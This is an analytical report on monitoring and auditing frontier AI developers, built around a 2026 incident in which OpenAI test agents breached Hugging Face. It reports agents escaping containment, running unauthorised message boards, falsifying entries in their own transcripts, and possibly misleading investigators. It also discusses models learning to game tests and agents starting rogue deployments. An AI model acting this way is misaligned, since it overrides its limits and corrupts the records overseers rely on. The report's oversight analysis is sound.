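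Developers find many problems by using automatic classifiers to screen requests and answers as they happen, and by reviewing stored logs later, but these methods also miss many. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. Channels for users and outside researchers to report problems are therefore essential, but five of the 11 developers didn't mention one.

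### What became public about the Hugging Face attack

Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July 2026, according to Arkolith's *OpenAI Models Put AI Security Controls on Trial*. On 21 July, OpenAI said that its models had caused the intrusion during a test of their cyber capabilities, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* reported. For the five days between the two announcements, the public record did not link the intrusion to an AI developer.

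Hugging Face later published a 23-page report, and on 29 July OpenAI (2026) added details to its own announcement, which Fortune (2026) described as seven bullet points. By then OpenAI had found that the incident affected more outside organisations than it had first reported, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026). Anyone who had copied the first version into a database would have needed to correct it. OpenAI and outside investigators published full reports on 26 August, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

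The outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an unauthorised message board, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions, including the agents' unedited reasoning. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

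They also checked whether the data were complete by picking 100 of the agents' messages at random and looking for the action behind each one in the transcripts. From this sample, they concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board. Because many transcripts had gaps, the data captured a bit over 90% of it. On the first two visits, they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of intrusion. The broader set on the third visit led them to expand and revise their report significantly, which suggests that an investigation can depend heavily on who selects the evidence.

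Other evidence was unavailable. An internal research model ran about 95% of the agents, and the investigators couldn't test it because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure. The agreed scope left out several important questions:

- how far the security breach extended
- whether the agents had used the same message board to attack other targets
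- whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern
- whether OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation were adequate

The investigation covered events only up to 13 July, but OpenAI said the breach of its own systems continued after that. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators state that, except where the report says otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

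The transcripts weren't fully reliable either. More than 7% contained entries that agents had falsified, though all the cases the investigators found were small and easy to spot. The three investigators also had far too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% or so of the agents. They caught it making errors and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Records from outside the company, such as Hugging Face's logs, are particularly valuable in a case like this. In October METR argued that developers should protect the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical infrastructure.

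The investigation was still much more informative than a company statement alone. Fortune (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who criticized its narrow scope and said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation in this way. The comparison is fair to the extent that OpenAI could have refused the investigation.

### From one entry to a re-check

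The Hugging Face attack shows how one entry could prompt a re-check:

1. The evaluator identifies the model version and its configuration. Here that means the internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, both running as agents in a cyber test. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block GPT-5.6 Sol from carrying out cyberattacks.
2. The evaluator finds the earlier safety claim that the event contradicts. The attack disproved the assumption that OpenAI's test environment kept agents away from the internet and from one another. It didn't directly disprove claims about the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which has the filters. Wijk and colleagues thought these would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but testing this was outside their scope.
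3. The evaluator re-tests the system in its original configuration and again after the fix. Rare failures need many runs. If a failure used to occur in one run in 100, an evaluator would need about 300 runs without one to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.
4. The evaluator looks for the same flaw in other systems. OpenAI's researchers told the investigators that the models involved had been creating unauthorised message boards since at least May. Other companies' agents had also done so, so re-testing one model would have been too narrow.
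5. The developer or database records the correction, including what changed, when, and the result of the new test. Sidhu and colleagues propose a single identifier to link the first, follow-up and final reports. They would also label each fact as known, estimated or unknown, so a later reader can see which details to check again.

The third step requires access to the model. METR published a framework for such investigations in July. According to The Decoder, outside researchers would need to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour. They would also need complete transcripts, interviews with staff and a way to search the training data for similar incidents. OpenAI may have had good security reasons to lock away its internal model, but doing so prevented the most direct test of why the attack happened.

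Checking other companies' systems for the flaw is the hardest step to assign, because each developer can examine only its own. A regulator that receives reports from every developer could warn the rest without naming the one that reported the flaw. The reports would have to describe the flaw in enough detail for other developers to look for it.

### Incidents that regulators hear about late

Under California's narrow definition, OpenAI may not have had to report the Hugging Face attack, since there were no reported deaths or injuries. The exception for deception might apply because the agents looked for ways to falsify their own records, but only if this materially increased catastrophic risk. Whitford (2026), in *Autonomous hacks show gap in US frontier AI risk response*, describes the wider problem as serious incidents in training and testing that don't pose an imminent catastrophic risk.

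On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had submitted a serious-incident report about a German wiki that its agents had taken over. OpenAI may not have had to file the report. Hennis, who writes for a consultancy that offers AI compliance training, doubts that the event met the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, since nobody died and critical infrastructure kept working. The Code of Practice states that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing", which encourages developers to report doubtful cases. The Code also suggests searching public forums, which might have revealed the agents' activity on the wiki sooner.

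The Commission didn't say when the report arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether it was late. OpenAI's agents also gained access to a portal for Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme mainly for older people. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it on 10 September. If a record gives only the month of discovery, the delay could have been from 10 to 40 days, so nobody could use the record to check a 15-day deadline. Sidhu and colleagues identify vague dates as a general weakness of incident forms, which don't always specify how precise a date has to be.

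In a letter to OpenAI, a US senator asked the company to describe by 24 September every incident in which its agents had escaped containment and done something unauthorised (Capitol Releases, 2026). The senator also asked how OpenAI had failed to notice nearly 20,000 messages that its agents had posted on public websites over several weeks.

On 6 November the European Commission followed up its August requests with further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, which kinds had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them and how the companies had changed their practices afterwards.

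These basic questions are still unanswered four months after the Hugging Face attack. The Commission's Henna Virkkunen told journalists that both companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission still lacked a complete picture. ECO also reported that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. A total number of incidents would be of little use unless both companies counted the same way, so the Commission would need to tell them whether 700 agents attacking one platform count as one incident or 700.

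### Estimating how many incidents are missing

A regulator can use company reports and press coverage together to estimate how many incidents it has missed. Suppose companies report 40 incidents in a year, journalists find 30, and 12 are on both lists. The regulator then knows of 58 different incidents.

If the press finds incidents independently of what companies report, its 30 are a fair sample of them all. Companies reported 12 of those 30, or 40%. Their 40 reports should therefore be about 40% of the total:

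total ≈ (reported × found in the press) / in both = (40 × 30) / 12 = 100

This suggests that 42 incidents are on neither list. Ecologists use the same method to estimate an animal population from two rounds of trapping. Even if the two lists are independent, numbers this small give only a rough estimate, with a 95% range of about 65 to 130 incidents in total.

In practice the lists are unlikely to be independent, because a company may report an incident after a journalist calls. Suppose this happened with four of the 12 incidents on both lists. Without the press coverage, companies would have reported 36 incidents, and only eight would have been on both lists:

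total ≈ (36 × 30) / 8 = 135

The first estimate was too low by 35, and the number of unknown incidents rises from 42 to 77. Each prompted report adds one incident to both the company list and the overlap. Because the overlap is smaller than the company list, it grows by a larger proportion, which lowers the estimate.

The estimate is also lowered when a company's announcement leads to press coverage, or when serious incidents are more likely to be on both lists. Other errors raise it. If the regulator failed to recognise that two differently worded entries described the same incident, the overlap would fall from 12 to 11 and the estimate would rise to 109. The estimate can't include incidents that neither companies nor journalists could have noticed, because those incidents don't affect the calculation.

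The estimate is therefore most useful as a rough minimum, if the regulator has matched the entries carefully. To correct the estimate for prompted reports, the regulator would need to know when the company discovered each incident, when a journalist first contacted the company and when the company filed its report. The Commission could ask for these dates on its reporting form.

### Why a rising count may reflect better detection

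The number of recorded incidents depends on three things:

recorded incidents = amount of use × incidents per use × share recorded

Mengesha and colleagues warn that raw counts mix these together. Another invented example shows how misleading this can be:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs | 1 million | 2 million |
| Incidents per run | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Actual incidents | 100 | 100 |
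| Share recorded | 20% | 40% |
| Recorded incidents | 20 | 40 |

The recorded count doubles, although the actual number of incidents stays the same and each run becomes half as risky.

A developer can partly separate the effects of better detection from those of worse behaviour by running its new detection software on last year's stored logs. If the software finds another 20 incidents in those logs, that increase comes from better detection. This works only if the developer has kept the logs, and keeping them may conflict with promises to delete customers' data.

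Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating use and harm separately, then comparing two periods. They call a problem "escalating" if both use and harm per use are rising, and "mitigating" if use is rising but harm per use is falling. It is "concentrating" if fewer people are exposed but each faces a greater risk, and "receding" if both are falling. When the evidence is too weak, they leave the problem unclassified.

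Their main example is the question about chatbots and self-harm. They estimated that relevant conversations among US users rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, and that those in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. They classified the problem as "mitigating" because these harmful conversations fell from 60% to 33% of the relevant ones, even though their number grew by two-thirds. After allowing for uncertainty, they gave that classification a probability of 58.6%, compared with 9.8% for "escalating" and 31.6% for no classification.

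The trend is more believable than the totals. Mengesha and colleagues estimated the totals by applying OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every chatbot. OpenAI had measured the share of bad answers in particularly challenging conversations, so applying that share to all relevant conversations probably overstates the harm. If the overstatement is similar in both years, it largely cancels out when the years are compared.

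There seems to be demand for this kind of analysis. Mengesha and colleagues interviewed 42 people who work on AI risk and received 44 questionnaire responses, 29 of them from interviewees. Ninety per cent considered the project's aims needed or greatly needed, and 80% would use the method. However, people who agree to discuss incident monitoring are probably more interested in it than most.

The method is weakest for deliberate attacks. Mengesha and colleagues couldn't classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers don't declare what they are doing and most failed attempts go unreported. Reporting biases cancel out only if they stay the same, and press attention to AI hacking probably differed before and after July 2026. A reliable trend for cyberattacks would need a consistent record of both failed and successful attempts. For attacks that use a developer's own models, much of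 that evidence is in the developer's logs.

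## What if the monitored company controls the data?

The monitored company holds most of the evidence, so an assessor has to ask how that evidence could be misleading. The company may not know what is happening, or may not record it. It may also share only some of its records, influence test conditions, or lie. A remedy for one of these problems often does nothing for another. For example, a large fine for lying won't make a company disclose a fault it hasn't noticed.

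### Five problems and their remedies

A monitored company may not know that its own safeguards have failed. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a safety classifier and revised an earlier risk rating as a result. For most of that time, Anthropic could have answered every question about the safeguard honestly and still been wrong, because finding the gap required testing.

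A company that knows about a problem may still have no record of it. If it deletes its logs after 30 days, it can't answer a question about an event two months ago, and no auditor can recover the data. A rule requiring companies to keep certain records for a set time would prevent this, but it has to be in place before anyone needs the records.

Selection is harder to spot, because everything the company shares may be true. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR could correct the public version only because it had read the private one too. It calculated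 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

Companies can also influence a test before it starts. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out that when outside assessors use non-public information, developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of their assessments. An evaluator who gets a week with an early version of a model may report accurately on that version but miss what the company releases a month later.

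| Problem | Remedies that fit | What helps little |
|---|---|---|
| The company doesn't know | Outsiders attack the safeguards; users and researchers report flaws | Penalties for false statements |
| It doesn't record | A duty to keep certain records; adverse inference if they are missing | Inspection after the event |
| It selects what to share | The auditor chooses the records and checks them against outside sources | A larger sample from the company's selection |
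| It shapes the test | Unannounced tests, under conditions the auditor chooses | More runs of the same test |
| It states something false | Whistleblowers, outside records and penalties | More written questions |

### METR's four-company pilot

An early remedy was to send the company written questions. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist", and METR's *Progress Report* (2025) records that the answers made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading. A checklist can catch misunderstandings about the set-up, but it does little to prevent selective or false answers because the company writes them.

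METR asked for much more in its 2026 pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which ran between 16 February and 16 March. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the pilot, which examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public report after the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose. METR also drew on its own tests of public models, published documents, and a recent exercise in attacking one company's safeguards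 from the inside.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

The companies couldn't veto the public report. Some earlier agreements had required METR to submit its evaluation reports for approval. This time METR sent the companies a draft as notice a week before the planned publication date, and made minor edits in response to comments. In June, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) called the result the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risks from AI development to date. That may well be right, but METR also says that it didn't design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

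One weakness was that, until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could withdraw for any reason without METR telling anyone. Four companies finished, but readers can't tell whether any others started. If a fifth company, with the weakest monitoring, had started and then left, the report would make the industry look safer than it was, even if every sentence in it were accurate.

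The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR noted a redaction only if it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admits was a subjective call. It says that companies removed several interesting details that supported its main claims and that it didn't note these removals. Readers therefore can't tell whether a passage without a note had no redactions or had some that METR didn't consider highly relevant.

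METR says it accepted these terms because it needs good working relationships with the companies. It says this need affected the design of the pilot, including the silent exit, and smaller decisions, such as how readily it contested redactions. It tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR lists these omissions among the effects of its relationships, which suggests that they were not only ordinary caution and that it might have treated an equally weak but flattering claim differently.

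METR stands by its conclusions. One reader commented below METR's summary that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". That seems correct as long as participation is voluntary.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In its next exercise, from August to October 2026, METR studied only Anthropic, this time to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's own AI research. Four METR researchers worked on it for 11 weeks, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

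Anthropic gave METR far more information than a published report would contain. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list, which includes test scores for unreleased models, training compute in many areas, records of algorithmic efficiency, spending on AI agents, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive to share even with METR.

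| | Four-company pilot | Assessment of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 16 February to 16 March 2026 | Mid-August to late October 2026 |
| Question | Could internal agents start a rogue deployment? | How much is AI speeding up AI research? |
| Company's control over the text | Approved the use of its non-public information and could redact or anonymise it | Could redact any non-public information |
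| What METR disclosed about redactions | Only those it considered highly relevant to its conclusions | Whether there were any, and a description of each one important to its conclusions |
| Main conclusion | Small rogue deployments were plausible, highly robust ones weren't | Capabilities were probably improving at about twice the earlier rate |

METR could now say more about redactions, but there were many more of them. Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the full report, which was about 100 pages long. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what kind of evidence is missing.

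Readers can't know how they would have interpreted the redacted evidence. METR says that much of it had several plausible readings, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty. Some of the remaining evidence was weaker. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the company's best internal model considered themselves about 12 times as productive as without AI, a figure from informal polls and interviews. METR calls such self-reports challenging to interpret.

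The estimate of a doubled rate is uncertain too. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true multiplier were 1.3 or 3. It thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration, and it found no significant bottleneck that would stop progress within a year. But it isn't confident in that finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed data. An evaluator who had stopped earlier would have published a different answer, which is a good argument for giving evaluators deep access.

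METR has criticised Anthropic despite depending on it for access. In May, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey had a small sample and imprecise questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the section relied substantially on non-public evidence. METR had seen a draft of an internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

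For the August report, METR had the private version and extensive internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An evaluator under Anthropic's influence would have had a strong reason to leave out this second judgment.

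There are still reasons for concern about METR's independence. According to Mother Jones, a co-author of the acceleration report received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR's new policy would require that person to step aside. METR also acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but companies give it access and tokens for running their models.

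### Sampling records that someone has already sorted

Access to a company's records is less useful if the company can remove some of them first. Suppose a developer must monitor every internal agent run and has 100,000 run records, of which 1,000 (1%) show a breach. An auditor who reads 300 records at random will find at least one breach with probability

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

If 1,000 of an archive's 100,000 records show a breach, an auditor who reads only 300 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. But if the company deletes those 1,000 records first, the auditor will find nothing, even after reading all 99,000 that remain. Deleting just 900 of them cuts the auditor's chance of finding a breach to 26%.

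A bigger sample can't solve this, because the calculation is valid only if the auditor draws from the complete set. To check that the set is complete, the auditor needs a list that the company didn't prepare, such as a cloud provider's log of the same 100,000 runs. Comparing the two totals would be enough to show that 1,000 records were missing.

A careful developer might replace the deleted records with 1,000 invented ones so that the totals matched. The auditor should therefore also pick 300 runs from the cloud provider's log and ask the developer for its record of each. Since 1% of the runs in the log have no genuine record, the auditor has a 95% chance of picking at least one of them. The developer would then have to explain the gap or forge a record to fit a particular run.

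Financial auditors do both kinds of check. To find invented entries, they take entries from the company's books and look for the underlying documents, which they call vouching. They find omissions by starting from the documents and checking that each one appears in the books, which they call tracing.

The outside list has to cover the activity in question, and often it won't. A cloud provider may log jobs but not the thousands of actions an agent takes within one job. A developer with its own data centres may have no outside log. In those cases an auditor can use scattered evidence, such as customers' receipts or the logs of a company that an agent attacked, or can require developers to deposit a hash of each record when they create it. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack traced 100 messages to the agents' transcripts. This was the right kind of check, but OpenAI had supplied both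 the messages and the transcripts, so the investigators would have missed anything absent from both.

### Tests a company can prepare for

A company can defeat even a compulsory test by a government laboratory, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars. Regulators measured emissions indoors, with the car on rollers following a standard driving pattern. Volkswagen's software detected the test from signals such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure, and ran the emission controls fully only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

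More frequent laboratory tests would have found nothing. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the discrepancy in 2014 by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year, then admitted the deception in September 2015 after US regulators said they wouldn't approve its next diesel models until it explained the results. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

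An AI developer could end up in a similar position, shaping the test without planning to or knowing it, because a model can learn during training to recognise tests. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has taught models to game the benchmarks used to measure alignment.

Choosing better questions may not be enough to audit a company that can change its model afterwards. In *Under Manipulations, Are Some AI Models Harder to Audit?* (2024), Augustin Godinot and colleagues analysed an auditor who questions a platform's model to estimate, for example, whether it treats two groups of people equally. The platform can later change the model as long as the new version gives the same answers to the auditor's questions. They proved that if the model is flexible enough to fit any data, no strategy for choosing the questions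 does better than choosing them at random. Their result concerns fairness tests, so it doesn't transfer directly to dangerous capabilities, but it supports letting auditors do more than ask questions.

A company can also game a test by taking it many times and reporting only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, found that Meta tested 27 private versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good, their best score would on average be about two standard errors too high by luck. Auditors can prevent this by requiring a company to register every test before running it and to report all the results.

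### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much an audit proves. At higher levels, auditors assume less, rely less on what the company tells them, and examine more of the organisation. The table's fourth column is an inference from the definitions of these levels.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the audit can establish | What could still escape it | Status in January 2026 |
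|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information from the company | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Selective disclosure, and problems elsewhere in the company | The best existing practice; recommended for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and less of the company's word | Risks across the company as well as in one system | Deception that the company has prepared well | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
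| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions again | The state of the company's relevant systems, processes and risks, with more confidence | Significant deception, if well hidden | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Evidence strong enough to hold up if the company is lying | That there is no materially significant deception | Deception too small to matter | Not yet feasible |

Brundage and colleagues say that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are out of reach for technical and organisational reasons. The technical difficulty is clearest for AAL-4. To rule out significant deception, an auditor must show that the company has no hidden records or computing cluster, and most of the tools for doing this at scale have been designed but not built. There are also few qualified auditors, and companies have only begun to grant the access that AAL-2 would need. Brundage and colleagues recommend funding research on the missing tools and having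 the leading companies take part in early trials.

Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks, or up to 44 researcher-weeks, assessing Anthropic on one question. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four kinds of risk: misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. If each took as much work as METR's question, one audit would take more than three years of a single researcher's time, and the company's own staff would also have to spend weeks gathering data.

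By these definitions, METR's assessment seems to have had some of the depth of AAL-2 but not its breadth. A grade would be useful because a headline saying that METR had examined Anthropic could describe anything from a checklist to 11 weeks with internal data. Brundage and colleagues also propose that auditors state the conditions on which each finding depends, and that a finding lapse automatically when one of its conditions no longer holds.

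### Compute accounts and unannounced checks

Some remedies can be used before the upper levels are reached. One is compute accounting, which means reconciling the compute a company owns or rents with the uses it declares. A developer with 100,000 H100s has 216 million chip-hours in a 90-day quarter. If the hours it declares for training, research, serving customers and idle time add up to 203.5 million, it has 12.5 million left to explain. That is enough to train the 200-billion-parameter example model if the chips run at 40% of their 16-bit peak.

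In this example, the unexplained compute is 6% of the total, and an auditor would probably notice. At OpenAI's estimated size of 1.74 million H100-equivalents, the same secret training run would take up only 0.3% of a quarter's chip-hours, and an auditor could easily mistake it for rounding error or maintenance. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take up about 18%. Compute accounting is therefore much better at finding a hidden frontier model than a hidden small one. It also fails if the developer labels a training run as work done to serve customers, so the auditor needs to sample individual jobs as well.

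Unannounced checks limit the company's control over test conditions. An auditor can send prompts through an ordinary customer account, or pick a run record and ask to see it within the hour, which leaves little time to forge it. These checks work best when the company can't tell which activity is the check, which was the advantage of testing Volkswagens on public roads. If a model can recognise a test from its content, surprise helps only if the prompts also look like ordinary use.

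Auditors with permanent access can inspect a system on any day, which makes them harder to prepare for than a delegation that arrives on a known date. In October 2026, six METR employees received Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

### Whistleblowers, penalties and refusals

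Employees may know things that are missing from the records an auditor receives. The chance that one of them speaks up depends on how many know. If 50 employees know about a false statement and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 64%. If only three know, it is 6%. Colleagues influence one another, so these numbers are only illustrative, but whistleblowing is probably best at exposing deceptions that need many participants.

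Contracts can discourage employees from disclosing what they know. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had made departing staff choose between signing a lifelong non-disparagement agreement and risking their vested equity, a practice OpenAI then dropped. California's SB 53 now bars frontier developers from preventing or punishing certain disclosures about catastrophic risk, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who notices an undeclared training run would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. In the EU, the AI Office has accepted anonymous reports through its own channel since November 2025.

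SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable ones made in good faith. Whether a fine deters a company depends on the size of the fine and the chance of detection. Suppose a regulator catches one false statement in ten. At California's maximum of $1 million, the expected cost of a lie is $100,000, which is trivial for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be €600 million, making the expected cost €60 million. Volkswagen agreed in 2017 to pay $4.3 billion in US criminal and civil penalties, but only after regulators had passed its cars for years.

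Penalties also encourage careful wording. A company that has never looked for breaches can truthfully say it isn't aware of any. Regulators can reduce this problem by asking how and when the company looked, and what that search would have missed.

If a company refuses to answer, an auditor can draw an adverse inference, which means assuming the missing evidence would have been unfavourable. US trade law already lets the Commerce Department do this when companies don't cooperate with its investigations. Regulators' refusal to approve Volkswagen's new diesels had a similar effect, because it made staying silent worse for the company than explaining. The equivalent for an AI developer might be a ban on relying on a safety claim, or releasing the model, until someone outside the company has checked the evidence.

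Such a rule could be unfair if it punished every refusal. Under its current agreement with Anthropic, METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, all of which companies have ordinary reasons to protect. It would be reasonable to agree in advance on what a company may withhold, and to draw the inference only when it refuses something else without offering a substitute. The rule should also treat withholding evidence from an auditor differently from withholding it from the public. For example, METR had already seen most of the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report.

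### The case for confidentiality

Companies have good reasons to keep some of this evidence private. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites two common ones, misuse and competition. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions. He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing exactly what is driving the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risk METR is worried about.

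McCandlish's argument is stronger for specific research methods than for the general scale of the speed-up, which Anthropic allowed METR to publish. OpenAI has also released research on how much AI is speeding up its own work, with data that Mother Jones describes as richer than those in METR's report on Anthropic. OpenAI's findings may have been less sensitive, since it saw only a small increase in its rate of progress. Still, its decision to publish suggests that a company can release a fair amount of this evidence without ruining itself.

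Evaluators can also leak data, which a company would have to consider before sending its training data to a small nonprofit like METR. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, it saw attackers systematically probe its systems and try, unsuccessfully, to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

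The usual answer is to give auditors secure access. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies routinely show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers. They suggest letting a few members of the audit team see the most sensitive material on the company's premises, under a strict non-disclosure agreement, so that no copy leaves the building. They also suggest using AI to summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to share directly. However, if the company supplies the AI, it again controls what the auditor learns. Investigators from METR and Redwood also caught OpenAI's model making errors when they used it to analyse the Hugging Face transcripts.

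Control over publication is often the harder part of the negotiation. According to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and Anthropic later became more open. Anthropic is now developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, but the company can require redactions, which they can publicly dispute. METR, in the highest tier, has access like an employee's and publication rights similar to those in the middle tier. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices but can require narrowly defined redactions.

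Under these terms, a reader may learn that METR disagrees with a redaction but can't judge who is right. It would help if a second qualified reader saw the full text. Brundage and colleagues propose giving unredacted reports to company boards and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. A regulator with the full 100 pages could check whether METR's estimate of a doubled rate follows from the evidence, without revealing anything to Anthropic's competitors.

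## Who should monitor, and how often?

Even an auditor who has seen all the evidence can vouch for a company only as it was at the time of the audit, so someone has to keep checking. Outside auditors could visit periodically, evaluators could work inside the company, a government could assign supervisors to it, or software could check a continuous feed of data. Developers have begun to accept periodic audits and evaluators working inside the company, mostly by choice. No government is known to have assigned a permanent team to a single frontier developer.

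| Arrangement | Access | Powers | Independence | Cost | Present use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic outside audit | Selected records and staff, for weeks or months | Can publish findings, within the contract | The developer usually chooses the auditor and may pay | A small team for each audit | METR's four reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in 2026; compulsory in Illinois from 2028 |
| Evaluators inside the company | Close to an employee's at best | As above, plus informal influence on staff | As above, with closer social ties | A standing team at each company | Anthropic since October; narrower pilots at OpenAI |
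| Dedicated government supervisors | Whatever the law lets them demand | Can compel answers and impose penalties | No need for the company's goodwill, but a risk of capture | Highest; the industry can pay through fees | Large banks and nuclear plants |
| Automated feeds | Standardised data only | Can raise an alarm | Depends on who controls the software and its inputs | Low per reading, but people must investigate alarms | Securities trading; developers' own internal monitoring |

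A developer that refuses a request from an auditor or evaluator faces some bad publicity, but refusing a supervisor can be illegal. Automated feeds catch fast changes, but they also produce false alarms. Suppose a feed covers a million agent runs a day and wrongly flags one in 1,000. Checking those 1,000 alarms at ten minutes each would take 167 hours a day, which is the work of about 21 people on eight-hour shifts.

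### Matching the interval to the rate of change

Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, so they would set how often each thing is checked by how fast it changes. Auditors would periodically conduct in-depth reviews of slow-moving matters, such as governance and safety culture. A major release or serious incident would trigger an extra review. Software would continuously check whatever changes fastest, such as a model's responses to customers' programs and the settings it runs under.

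Monitoring governance once or twice a year seems right and would fit existing duties. California requires a yearly review of a large developer's risk framework, and the EU's Code requires reports on the most capable models every six months. That would be too slow for capabilities, which can grow several-fold in a year. METR designed its four-company exercise to be repeated periodically and to cover each company as a whole, so its timing wouldn't depend on when any company releases a model.

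A model's release alone is a poor trigger for checks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It also points out that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal deployment. A better set of triggers would include the start of a large training run and the first internal use of a new model.

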